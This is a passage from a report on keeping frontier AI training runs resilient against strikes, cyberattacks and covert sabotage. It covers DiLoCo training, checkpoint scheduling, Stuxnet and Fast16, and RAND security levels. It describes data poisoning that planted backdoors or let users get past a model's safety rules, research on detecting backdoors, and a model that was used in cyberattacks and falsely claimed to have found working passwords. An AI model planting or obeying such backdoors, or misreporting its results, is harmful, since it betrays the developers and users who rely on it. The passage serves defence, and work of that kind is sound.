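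The sites now exchange one update every 100 steps instead of every step. On the 100-gigabit link, training a trillion-weight model would involve 160 seconds of communication after every 2,000 seconds of computing, or about 7 percent of the total time. DiLoCo went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI.

Later versions cut the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and sends them in turn while the chips keep computing. It also rounds each number to 4 bits, and together these changes reduce the bandwidth needed to about a hundredth of that of ordinary training. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a variant for models with more than 100 billion weights. SparseLoCo sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the weights, at 2 bits each, and saves what it leaves out to add to later updates.

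### The largest runs so far

| Run | Model | Hardware and links | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion weights | Up to 112 Nvidia H100 chips, internet | 82 percent |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion weights | Usually up to about 160 Nvidia B200 chips, 500 megabits per second down and 110 up | 94.5 percent |
| Google's test (2026) | 12 billion weights | Four US regions, 2 to 5 gigabits per second | About the same as at a single site |

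In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the largest training run over the ordinary internet. Volunteers, most of them with eight chips each, trained the model for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size, which was trained in a conventional cluster on almost twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this is good evidence that the method works but little evidence of how well it would work for frontier models.

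The Google run is closer to what a large developer would do. It was about as fast across the country as it was with all the chips in one place. That result is more useful than the comparison in the announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), which reports that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. The technical paper behind the announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because the conventional method lacked the bandwidth it would need in a serious project.

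All of this is far below frontier scale. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. Covenant-72B had 1.1 trillion tokens, so it took

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025, or roughly a thousand times as many. Frontier runs have probably grown since. Most of the gap exists because volunteers can't gather many chips. A developer with four one-gigawatt sites wouldn't have that problem, and Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at frontier scale, but nobody has publicly demonstrated this.

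The amount of computing the method wastes is also uncertain. When sites train separately, their models diverge, and some of what they learn cancels out in the average. Epoch AI estimates that eight sites need 1.5 times as much computing as one to get the same result. On the same trend, four sites would need about 1.3 times as much, so a 100-day run would take 130 days.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues found almost no loss in quality when they trained a model with five billion weights on eight separate groups of chips. It averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, against 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. But the largest model in their comparisons of this kind had only nine billion weights, and scores fell slightly with 16 groups. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow. A developer should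 probably budget for an extra cost of up to 30 percent, though the increase could be much smaller.

### When one site disappears

Losing a site stops ordinary training, just as losing a chip does, and the software has to restart the run on the remaining chips. "Elastic" training software does this automatically, but every chip still sits idle while the system reconfigures.

With plain DiLoCo, the surviving sites finish the round and then wait to exchange updates with the missing one. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* calls this exchange brittle when a site is slow or fails, and proposes a looser mixing of updates that copes better with broken links. DiLoCo-style training also works when only some copies of the model are averaged in a given round, but the software has to be written to proceed without the others.

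Decoupled DiLoCo is designed to keep training when sites drop out. A central program, the synchronizer, collects model fragments from whichever sites respond and waits briefly for slow ones. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data and zero weight to missing sites. If a site returns after a long absence, it copies the current model from a healthy site and applies the updates that arrived during the copying. In Google's set-up, each site sends each fragment once every 24 steps, so destroying a site loses roughly 24 steps of that site's unshared work, or eight minutes if each step takes 20 seconds.

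Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds on average. With eight separate groups, the system kept 88 percent of its capacity doing useful work, against 58 percent for ordinary training with elasticity. Google's announcement compares the 88 percent with 27 percent, the figure for ordinary training without elasticity. The faults were random and were then repaired. The engineers also removed entire groups and brought them back, but a strike would remove a site for months or years.

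The run would then continue more slowly. If one of four equal sites is destroyed halfway through a 100-day run, the remaining 50 days of work would take about 67 days, or 100 days if two sites are destroyed.

The synchronizer is a weak point because it holds the master copy of the model. Google runs it on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips, and keeps it going when a group of chips drops out. This handles hardware faults well, but a strike could destroy the processors along with the chips. The other sites would still have recent copies of the model but no way to combine their work, so a developer that fears an attack needs a standby synchronizer somewhere else.

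Covenant-72B gives some real-world evidence that training can tolerate participants coming and going. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with an average of 16.9 in each round and a maximum of 20. There were always more active volunteers than the system could use, so a replacement was usually ready, whereas a frontier developer won't have a spare gigawatt site to replace one it loses.

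### Checkpoints and the Young–Daly rule

If the whole run stops, the developer falls back on the last checkpoint. Frequent saving wastes computing time, but infrequent saving means losing more work when something fails. In 1974 John Young published a simple formula for the best interval, and John Daly later refined it to take account of recovery time, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) recounts. In its simplest form the Young–Daly rule is

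*T* ≈ √(2 × *S* × *F*),

where *T* is the time between checkpoints, *S* the time that training pauses for a save, and *F* the average time between failures.

The formula balances two costs. Saving takes up a share *S*/*T* of the time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so it destroys *T*/2 of work every *F* minutes, a share of *T*/(2*F*). The sum is smallest when the two shares are equal. With a one-minute save and a failure every 180 minutes,

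*T* ≈ √(2 × 1 × 180) = √360 ≈ 19 minutes.

Saves and lost work together then take up about 10.5 percent of the time. The total would be 21 percent with a save every five minutes and 18 percent with a save every hour.

Developers use this rule. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same formula for Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights, whose developers saved every 48 minutes. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found 6.5 failures per thousand server-days on one cluster and 2.34 on another. The first cluster fails almost three times as often, but it should save only about 1.7 times as often, because the ideal saving rate rises with the square root of the failure rate.

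Many large systems now write checkpoints in the background and pause for only a few seconds, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). With a five-second pause, the best interval in the example falls from 19 minutes to about five and a half. Better recovery lengthens the best interval. *Leto* (2026) describes a system that recovers from some failures on the surviving hardware without loading a checkpoint. If that works for three failures in four, only a quarter as many failures need a checkpoint, and the best interval doubles from 19 minutes to 38.

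The rule depends on failures being equally likely at any moment. On the 504-chip cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, which saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours, the average loss was 0.98 hours, close to the 1.1 hours that the rule predicts. But that average includes planned stops, which operators often made just after a checkpoint, losing only a few minutes of work. Unexpected failures could lose two or three hours of work.

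### Why a strike calls for distant copies

A strike also breaks the rule's assumption that the checkpoint survives. If every checkpoint is on the same campus as the chips, an attack can destroy the whole run, however often the software saves. The amount of work lost then depends on when the last copy left the site.

The risk of a strike may be close to zero for years and then rise sharply within a day, perhaps too quickly for anyone to change the copying schedule. It would therefore be a mistake to set that schedule by treating a strike as a random fault. If a developer expected one strike every ten years and each copy paused training for a minute, the formula would recommend a copy only every 54 hours.

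Developers can easily send frequent copies of a training run to a distant site. A full checkpoint contains the weights and the optimizer's records of past gradients, and is about three times the size of the weights. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up 12 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit link can carry in 16 minutes. A developer that sends a copy every hour would lose half an hour of work on average if the training site were destroyed. An idle day at a gigawatt site wastes about $14 million by the earlier estimate, so the average loss would be about $0.3 million. With weekly copies, it would be $49 million.

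A copy of the training run should be on a different power grid and out of reach of weapons aimed at the original. Amazon's customers in the Gulf learned this when drones damaged several of its availability zones in the same small country.

If each site in a multi-site training run saves its state on its own schedule, the saved states may not be consistent with each other. In Google's system, the synchronizer's normal messages carry a marker, and each site saves its state when the marker arrives. If a site has failed, the checkpoint leaves it out, and the site later restores its state from another site.

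Developers also need old checkpoints. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval* points out that the usual formula assumes operators notice an error almost at once. If damage to the model goes unnoticed for a week, every hourly copy from that week contains it. Thirty daily checkpoints of 12 terabytes take up 360 terabytes, which is little storage for a company this size. At least one recent copy should be offline, where an intruder on the network can't alter it, and staff should regularly try to restart a small part of the run from it.

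### More copies against loss, fewer against theft

Each extra copy of the model makes it less likely that an attack destroys every copy, but more likely that a rival steals one. Suppose an attack destroys each copy with probability 0.3, a rival steals each copy with probability 0.05, and these events are independent. Both numbers are invented.

| Complete copies | Chance that all are destroyed | Chance that at least one is stolen |
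|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 percent | 5 percent |
| 2 | 9 percent | 10 percent |
| 3 | 2.7 percent | 14 percent |
| 4 | 0.8 percent | 19 percent |
| 5 | 0.2 percent | 23 percent |

The second copy cuts the risk of loss by 21 percentage points, but the fourth cuts it by only about 2. Each added copy raises the risk of theft by 4 to 5 points. If theft and loss were equally harmful, a developer facing these risks should stop at three copies.

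DiLoCo worsens the conflict between keeping copies and preventing theft, because every site needs a complete copy of the model to train on. A run spread over four sites has four copies before any backups. The sites also have to exchange updates throughout the run, so they can't disconnect from outside networks.

A developer can store several encrypted backups at little risk, because a thief can't read them without the key. The key also has to survive, and one standard technique is to divide it among, say, five people in different places, so that restoring it takes at least three of them. Encryption helps much less at the training sites, where the chips have to work with unencrypted weights. It therefore makes sense to train at few sites, keep several encrypted backups elsewhere, and focus the defences against intruders on the training sites.

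A developer could also split the model across sites, so that a thief at one site would get only a fragment. Epoch AI describes small models that the company Pluralis trained this way, mainly so that people with modest hardware could take part. But without backups, splitting is a poor choice for a developer worried about a strike, because losing any site means losing part of the model. If four sites each hold a different quarter and each independently survives with probability 0.7, the whole model survives with probability 0.7⁴, or 24 percent.

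### The limits of dispersal

Now suppose that four training sites each hold a complete copy and that each survives an attack with probability 0.7, independently. The chance of losing all four is

0.3⁴ = 0.0081,

or about 0.8 percent, against 30 percent for a single site. On average 70 percent of the capacity survives in both cases. Dispersal doesn't save more chips in this example. It makes it very unlikely that the developer is left with nothing, and gives it a 65 percent chance of keeping at least three of the four sites.

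The sites would rarely be fully independent, though. Add a 10 percent chance of a common-cause failure that disables all four at once. The chance of losing everything becomes

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0081 ≈ 0.107,

or 10.7 percent, about 13 times the earlier figure. Doubling the number of sites to eight lowers it only to 10.0 percent. Halving the common-cause risk lowers it to 5.8 percent. After the first few sites, money is better spent on making them independent than on adding more.

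A shared grid, such as the one that serves most of Texas, is the most obvious common cause.

Software is harder to separate, because all the sites have to run the same training program. A faulty update can crash them all, so the developer should try each update at one site first. Exchanging weights can also spread damage, since a bad contribution from one site becomes part of the model at every site. The Covenant-72B system tested contributions on small samples of data and scaled each contribution towards the typical size, so no participant could dominate the average. Such checks would be just as useful to a company that trusts all its own sites, though it might leave them out.

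Sites that buy chips, pumps or switchgear from the same supplier may share a defect. Google showed at small scale that one run can use two generations of its chips, of different speeds, with no clear loss of quality. Mixing suppliers is more work for engineers, and few developers have several sources of advanced chips.

Fibre cables owned by different companies can share a trench or a bridge, so one attack could cut several of them. Low-communication training can fall back on ordinary leased lines, but a run that needs petabits per second cannot. At 4 bits per weight, sending a trillion-weight update over a 5-gigabit link takes about 13 minutes, well under the 33 minutes needed for 100 training steps of 20 seconds each.

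The last common cause is a coordinated attack. A peer adversary that wants to stop a training run will try to hit all its sites within hours, and in a major war the chance of that could be far higher than 10 percent. Spreading the run still forces the attacker to find more sites and use more weapons. If the attack succeeds anyway, an encrypted checkpoint in a vault far from any data centre would preserve the work done so far.

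## Cyberattack and covert sabotage of training, and how they are detected

A checkpoint stored off-site is useful only if the model in it is sound, and an intruder who covertly corrupts a training run also corrupts every copy the developer makes afterwards. The few documented cases suggest that covert sabotage takes great skill and years of work, although Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotaging a rival's AI project is relatively easy. The cases also suggest that the victim may never find out.

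### Four ways in

Employees, contractors and administrators already have the access that an outside attacker would have to steal. Guo and Tomlinson warn that these insiders could steal a model, poison its data or sabotage the systems that train it. They count AI agents as insiders too, since developers now let agents work on code and systems. The main defence is to stop anyone from changing an important part of a training run alone. A second person approves each change, and a log that administrators can't edit records who did what. These controls slow research, and an approver who has to sign hundreds of changes a day won't read them closely.

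Supplied hardware and software can arrive compromised. IAPS warns that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling and power equipment as well as chips, and considers parts made in China especially risky. Firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a machine, is a particular worry because it stays in place when staff reinstall all other software. Tampered parts could leak data, give wrong results or fail at a moment the attacker chooses. A protected chip that checks all other software before it runs is a good defence against altered firmware, but not against a flaw built into the processor itself. Ordinary software needs checking too. In December 2022, attackers inserted a malicious component into the supply chain of PyTorch, which many AI developers use for training.

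Training data comes largely from the public internet, where anyone can plant text. According to *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model on it, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion weights. If each document had 1,000 tokens and the largest model trained on 260 billion, those documents made up about a millionth of its data. The planted behaviour was simple and frontier models are much larger, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model serve a foreign power. Developers can filter their data and record where each part came from, but filters will miss some malicious text they weren't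 designed to detect.

Computers also control a site's pumps, chillers and breakers, and the substations of the grid that supplies it. Tampering with these systems can stop a whole site, or it could slow the chips down, and a developer might blame the slowdown on poor equipment. The best protection is to keep these systems off the internet and the office network, with one-way links that let readings out but no commands in. Staff also need a few simple sensors that don't report through the control system, because an intruder who controls that system can falsify its readings.

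### Stuxnet and the corrupted simulations

Stuxnet, the best-known case of sabotage by software, drove the uranium-enriching centrifuges at Natanz beyond safe limits while the operators' screens showed normal values. The damage built up slowly, so that engineers would not be able to pinpoint the cause. The United States and Israel built Stuxnet, and a Dutch agent secretly installed it at Natanz in 2007, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. It went undetected for three years, until it spread outside Natanz and crashed other computers.

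By common estimates, Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced within months, a modest delay for such a large effort. Its discovery did further harm by leading Iranian engineers to distrust their equipment and suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong.

Fast16, a less famous malicious program from the same period, is a closer parallel to sabotage of AI training because it attacked a calculation. It was written in 2005, and the security firm SentinelOne published an analysis of it in April 2026. SentinelOne's researchers wrote that its makers wanted to "produce equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

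Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May, identified the malware's targets as two commercial programs for simulating explosions and impacts. The malware altered results only when the simulated material reached a density that uranium can reach only inside an exploding nuclear device. Nuclear experts told Zero Day that the target was almost certainly Iran's weapons programme. The evidence suggests that the United States, Israel or another ally made the malware, but nobody has proved it.

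An engineer who doubts a result will usually repeat the calculation on another computer. Fast16 copied itself across the local network, so the second computer gave the same wrong answer. Its makers also targeted up to ten builds of the simulation software, and they added support for an older build after a newer one. Symantec suggests that users may have gone back to the older version to escape the strange results, and that the attackers then targeted that version too.

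It is unclear how much Fast16 achieved. Symantec notes that an expert might have spotted inconsistencies, because Fast16 changed some values but not related ones. The physicist David Albright thinks it mainly wasted the engineers' time and lowered their morale. There is no evidence of whether the victims ever found it.

Vikram Thakur of Symantec called the expertise and effort behind Fast16 "massive". An attacker would need similar knowledge to corrupt a training run without stopping it, and would have to keep up with code that the developer may change every day. But a cluster has many thousands of nearly identical machines running the same software, so an error that works on one can work on all.

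### Why sabotage looks like ordinary failure

Large training runs often go wrong without sabotage. Some failures stop the run, but sometimes a chip produces a wrong number and keeps running, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces most cases to defects that show up only under certain conditions or after long use. Google's Gemini team estimated that such errors could affect its training every week or two.

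Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that a fault can look like harmless noise, briefly raise the model's error, or make its weights diverge permanently from those of a fault-free run.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested which faults leave lasting damage. They trained two small models, corrupted 100,000 numbers in one part of the calculation during 1 percent of the training steps, and compared the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with that of clean runs. Some faults caused a large jump in the loss that later faded. Others barely changed the loss at the time but left the largest gap from the clean runs at the end. An alarm that reacts only to sudden jumps would therefore miss some of the worst damage. Both models were thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, so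 the pattern may not hold at full scale.

Ordinary faults are also so common that even a good test for sabotage produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that a developer investigates 500 unexplained faults, of which one is sabotage. Its test recognises sabotage 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary faults. The test will flag about five ordinary faults, so the chance that any one alarm is real is

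0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4.99) ≈ 15 percent.

Hidden behaviours in a finished model are just as ambiguous. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on a multi-year US intelligence research programme to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input switches on. It finds that models often develop similar weaknesses on their own, for example by learning that cows always stand on grass. An attacker can exploit such a weakness whether or not anyone planted it.

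*AI Integrity* is more optimistic about crude sabotage, and argues that a developer can detect it fairly easily with performance tests. The tests would probably show that a model performs poorly, but not why. A developer whose new model disappoints will first suspect its data, the model's design or bad luck. It may spend months changing the data and design while the interference continues, much as Fast16's victims may have kept changing software versions.

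### Checking a run step by step

A developer can't examine every calculation, but several partial checks together leave much less room for interference.

The first detection method is a signed record of what the training run is supposed to do. A cryptographic fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint. The developer signs fingerprints of the code, settings and training data before the run starts, and adds one for every approved change. Each group of machines also records fingerprints of its results during the run. This takes very little computation. The record shows whether the run used the approved code and data, but not whether they were any good.

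The second check is to repeat some of the calculations elsewhere. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes picking random samples from records that the machines have already committed to, and recomputing them on several different kinds of trusted equipment. If the selection were known in advance, a compromised machine could produce correct results only for those samples. The proposal is meant for checking an untrusted data centre, but a developer could use the same approach on its own site.

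If a share *f* of the results is wrong and the checker repeats *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If one chip in a cluster of 100,000 always gives wrong results, repeating 300,000 randomly chosen pieces of work would catch it with a probability of 95 percent. Each piece is one chip's share of one training step. With a step every 20 seconds, the cluster does 432 million pieces a day, so the check would repeat less than 0.1 percent of a day's computing. Saving the inputs so that another machine can redo the work would probably add more overhead than the repetition.

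Fast16 shows why the checking machines have to be different from the machines they check. They should have separately built software, no shared network and preferably another supplier's chips. But different chips round numbers differently, so even untampered results won't match exactly. The checker has to accept small differences, and it will miss interference that stays within that margin. Identical chips can match exactly if the software fixes the order of every operation, but they may share a defect, so a careful developer would check with both identical and different chips.

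The best published detection figures are for accidental errors. Xia and colleagues run the most vulnerable part of the calculation twice and monitor the rest for unusual values. This increased running time by 1.65 to 6.76 percent on models with up to about a billion weights. In two sets of tests, it caught 71 percent and 63 percent of the errors they injected into the forward pass, the stage in which the model makes its predictions.

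At a gigawatt site, where an idle day wastes about $14 million, that extra time would cost between $0.2 million and $0.9 million a day. The false alarm rate was 0.061 percent. If that is a share of training steps, a run with a step every 20 seconds would have two or three false alarms a day, and each would require repeating only one step. Altenbernd and colleagues also respond to an alarm by recomputing the latest step, and tested this on models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

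These detection rates would probably be much lower against a deliberate attack. Xia and colleagues assume that a random fault won't corrupt the same calculation twice in the same way, but tampered software would. Their monitor compares each machine with the others, so it could also miss a change that affects all of them equally.

The third check compares the run's progress with a prediction. Developers train small models first and work out how the loss falls as computing grows. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. A common form of the prediction is

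loss ≈ *E* + *k* × *C*^(−0.15),

where *C* is the amount of computing, *k* is a constant and *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. The exponent is roughly what published studies have found. If sabotage raises the avoidable part of the loss by 2 percent, the developer has in effect lost 12 percent of its computing, or 12 days of a 100-day run.

If the avoidable part is 0.3, that rise is only 0.006. It would stand out in the experiments by Xia and colleagues, where the final losses of clean runs differed by less than 0.0005. But a developer that trains a frontier model only once can compare its loss only with the prediction, which is unlikely to be that precise. Developers can therefore use learning curves to detect heavy sabotage, but they are likely to miss light sabotage, which can still waste tens of millions of dollars.

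| Interference | Repeated calculations | Signed records | Learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that miscalculate | Likely to catch it | No help | Only if the damage is large |
| Unapproved change to the code | Catch it if the checker runs the approved code | Catch it | Only if the damage is large |
| Harmful change that someone approved | Miss it | Show who approved it | Only if the damage is large |
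| Poisoned data that makes the model worse | Miss it | Show where the data came from | Only if the damage is large |
| Poisoned data that plants a backdoor | Miss it | Show where the data came from | Misses it |

Backdoors are the biggest gap in detection. Reese and colleagues describe two main ways to look for them in a finished model. One searches the weights for statistical oddities, which is fast but works badly on large models. The other works backwards to find the input that triggers the hidden behaviour. It did better in the programme's tests but needs far more computing. They call detection unsolved for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search. Removing a known backdoor without harming the model is also unsolved.

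If a check finds tampering, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before it began. To find that point among 30 daily checkpoints, it can start from the middle one and replay a short stretch of training on trusted machines. If the result matches the record, the tampering started later; otherwise it started earlier. Halving the range each time finds the right day in about five tests, provided the tampering never paused once it had begun. Going back a week would throw away about $98 million of computing at a gigawatt site. If the training data was poisoned from the first day, there may be no clean checkpoint.

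A developer should therefore continuously run the checks that take few resources, because each extra day of undetected tampering wastes far more resources than a day of sampling uses. Restarting isn't always right, though, because the damage from some faults fades by itself, and a developer that rewinds training after every suspicious result would cause the delay a saboteur wants.

### Intruders in American utilities

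Attackers who can't get into a training site may already have access to the company that supplies its power. In February 2024 CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. It had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The choice of targets didn't fit ordinary spying, and the agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a major crisis or war.

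China denies this, but the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting and linked them to American support for Taiwan. The known cases may be a small fraction of the total, because the intruders mostly used tools already on the victims' systems, which makes them hard to detect. They were in the network of one small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts for more than 300 days.

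The response has been slow. In December 2023 the FBI obtained a court order and deleted malware from hundreds of routers that the group had used to disguise its traffic, but security firms saw the group rebuilding that network the following year. In June 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a standard requiring grid companies to monitor for intruders inside their most important control networks, and the first deadlines fall in 2028. The standard covers the high-voltage grid but not most local distribution or water companies, which tend to have the fewest security staff.

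A developer can't search its electricity supplier's network for intruders, so it should assume that grid power may fail at the start of a crisis, when the developer most wants to save a checkpoint and shut down in an orderly way. This is another reason to keep backup power for the pumps, storage and network, even at a site that can't afford it for the chips.

### RAND's security levels and its design for secure sites

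The five security levels that RAND matches to five kinds of attacker come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, months, up to $1 million |
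| 4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, years, up to $1 billion |

A peer adversary that has decided to stop a rival's most important training run belongs at Level 5. A later RAND report extends the scheme to the ideas behind a model's training, and finds that most leading developers may already do roughly what the lower levels require. Those levels are meant to defend against hobbyists and criminals, which leaves a large gap to Level 5.

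The levels also measure protection against theft, so a site could guard its weights very well and still let someone slow down or corrupt the training run. *AI Integrity* notes that there is no comparable framework for tampering. IAPS found no security standard of any kind for AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that frontier training sites are a distinct class of infrastructure because so much value is concentrated in them. Most AI companies don't have to report a breach. OpenAI kept one from the authorities in 2023 because it believed the intruder was a private individual.

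In August 2026 RAND published a Level 5 design for data centres that run finished models. The design divides the site into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which physically let information pass in only one direction. The components have as few features as possible, and engineers prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified. The software stays fixed, connections to the outside are limited, and few people may enter. RAND recommends such sites only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions are too tight for general use.

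Several of these features would also suit a training site. Strict separation keeps an intruder in one part from reaching the rest. A data diode can let training data in without giving anyone a way to take the model out. Mathematical proof is practical for small components, such as the gateway that admits new code or the chip that checks firmware.

Keeping the software fixed during a long training run would be much harder, because engineers change code and settings to deal with faults and disappointing results. A developer could freeze most of the software and send the remaining changes through a gateway that requires two approvals, though this would slow fixes. The developer could not prove the whole training system correct, because it contains millions of lines of code and changes too often.

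Limiting a site's connectivity conflicts with spreading a training run over several sites. A site that only runs a model sends out text, so it can cap its outgoing traffic. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to copy out a trillion-weight model stored at 16 bits per weight. A link of 5 gigabits per second, like those in Google's test across several regions, could carry the same model in 53 minutes. The link would also be constantly busy in normal use, so heavy traffic alone would not reveal a theft. A developer that wants both dispersal and Level 5 security would have to encrypt the traffic and allow connections only between its training sites.

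RAND's design protects a model's secrecy and integrity, but it doesn't guarantee that the site keeps running, and it can't protect copies kept elsewhere. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' own laptops. Moving those copies into a guarded building would be a much cheaper improvement than a new data centre.

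### Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender more

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Expert hackers have been scarce even for states; attackers struggle to predict what an attack will do; and secrecy rules get in the way of planning. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to ease the shortage of experts more than the other two problems.

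In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, partly because Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Models have improved considerably since then. Guo and Tomlinson write that attackers now exploit newly published flaws much sooner than they did in 2018, which leaves less time to fix them.

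AI helps defenders too. SentinelOne had a copy of Fast16 from 2019 but couldn't work out its purpose until its researchers tried AI. In a US government contest in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A developer can run such tools on its own source code and logs, which an outside attacker usually can't see.

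Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on how quickly the defender can install a repair. A developer can stop a run, update the software and restart from a checkpoint. A ten-minute interruption costs about $100,000 at a gigawatt site, much less than a successful attack would. A utility may use the same control equipment for decades and can often update it only during planned outages. AI is therefore likely to help attackers more against the grid than against the training software.

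Subtly sabotaging a training run should remain difficult for longer than breaking in. An attacker can use AI to write the code, but can't easily test its effect without a similar cluster and a copy of the developer's software. The interference has to be strong enough to do damage but weak enough that the developer doesn't notice. An attacker willing to be noticed has an easier job, because shutting down a cooling system, for example, requires much less knowledge of how the model learns.

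## Replacing chips, transformers and buildings after an attack

A developer can repair much of the damage from a cyberattack by restoring a clean checkpoint. After a missile strike or a large fire, the developer needs new equipment and can't train at full scale there until the last delivery arrives.

### From a damaged site to a working cluster

Crews first make the site safe by looking for unexploded weapons, checking that roofs and floors will hold, and isolating damaged cables. They then sort equipment into what works, what needs cleaning and what is scrap. Soot keeps corroding metal in damp air, so drying the halls within a few days can save more circuit boards than careful cleaning a month later.

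To restore power, engineers next test the surviving transformers and switchgear and replace what failed. Cooling crews flush the pipes, because a little debris can block the narrow channels in the metal plates on the chips. They then test the pipes under pressure. Once power and cooling work, technicians install racks, connect the optical fibres and run every chip under heavy load for several days to find the weak ones. Finally, the developer loads the last good checkpoint and repeats a short stretch of training with a known result before continuing the run.

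Many of these jobs can overlap. The owner can order replacements on the first day, before anyone has finished the survey, and electricians and pipe fitters can work in different rooms. But nobody can test the pumps properly without power, or run liquid-cooled chips without pumps. Counting from the day of the attack, the wait is roughly

wait ≈ max(power, cooling, building, chips) + final testing.

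Suppose new chips take 6 months and a new transformer takes 24. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores final testing. If the owner orders both at once, recovery takes 24 months. If the owner orders the chips only after the transformer has arrived, it takes 30. If the owner has a stored transformer that crews can install in 3 months and orders the chips immediately, recovery takes 6 months. Installing the transformer faster would not shorten this, because the chips would still take 6 months.

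In the 24-month case, the chips would sit without power for 18 months. At about $14 million a day, the delay would waste nearly $8 billion of their useful life. A sensible owner would postpone the chip order but would still have no training site for two years.

Part of a site can restart before the rest is repaired. If a site has ten equal transformers and needs eight at full load, four are enough to run half of it. It is therefore better to fully restore one group of halls than to partly restore all of them.

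The building may be quicker to replace than the equipment. In 2024 the AI company xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis into a site with 100,000 chips in 122 days, and Nvidia reported that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Meta has since put some clusters in large tents to save construction time. A developer could do the same after an attack, though a tent would not protect the equipment from another one. A permanent replacement needs far more material. The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates that a 100-megawatt AI site needs about 2,700 tons of copper and more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel.

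### How long deliveries take

Large power transformers are usually the slowest part of the electrical system to replace. In the second quarter of 2025 the average wait for one was 128 weeks, or almost two and a half years, according to *Making the connection* (2025), a survey by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie. The wait was 143 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid, which matters to a site with its own gas plant. In 2021 the average wait was about 50 weeks, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*.

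Newer estimates of transformer delivery times range widely. *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*, from the consultancy Rystad Energy, gives more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest. The solar industry journal pv magazine (2026) cites analysts at the accounting firm PwC who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. These figures can all be right, since some are averages and others are extremes. A planner should probably allow two to three years for a large unit.

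The main cause of the transformer shortage is demand from power companies and data centres. Power Magazine cites an estimate that American supply of power transformers would fall 30 percent short of demand in 2025, and reports that prices have risen 77 percent since 2019. Makers also can't build large transformers for stock as they do small ones. CWIEME Berlin, an industry trade fair, says each large unit has to meet the requirements of one project and pass its own tests.

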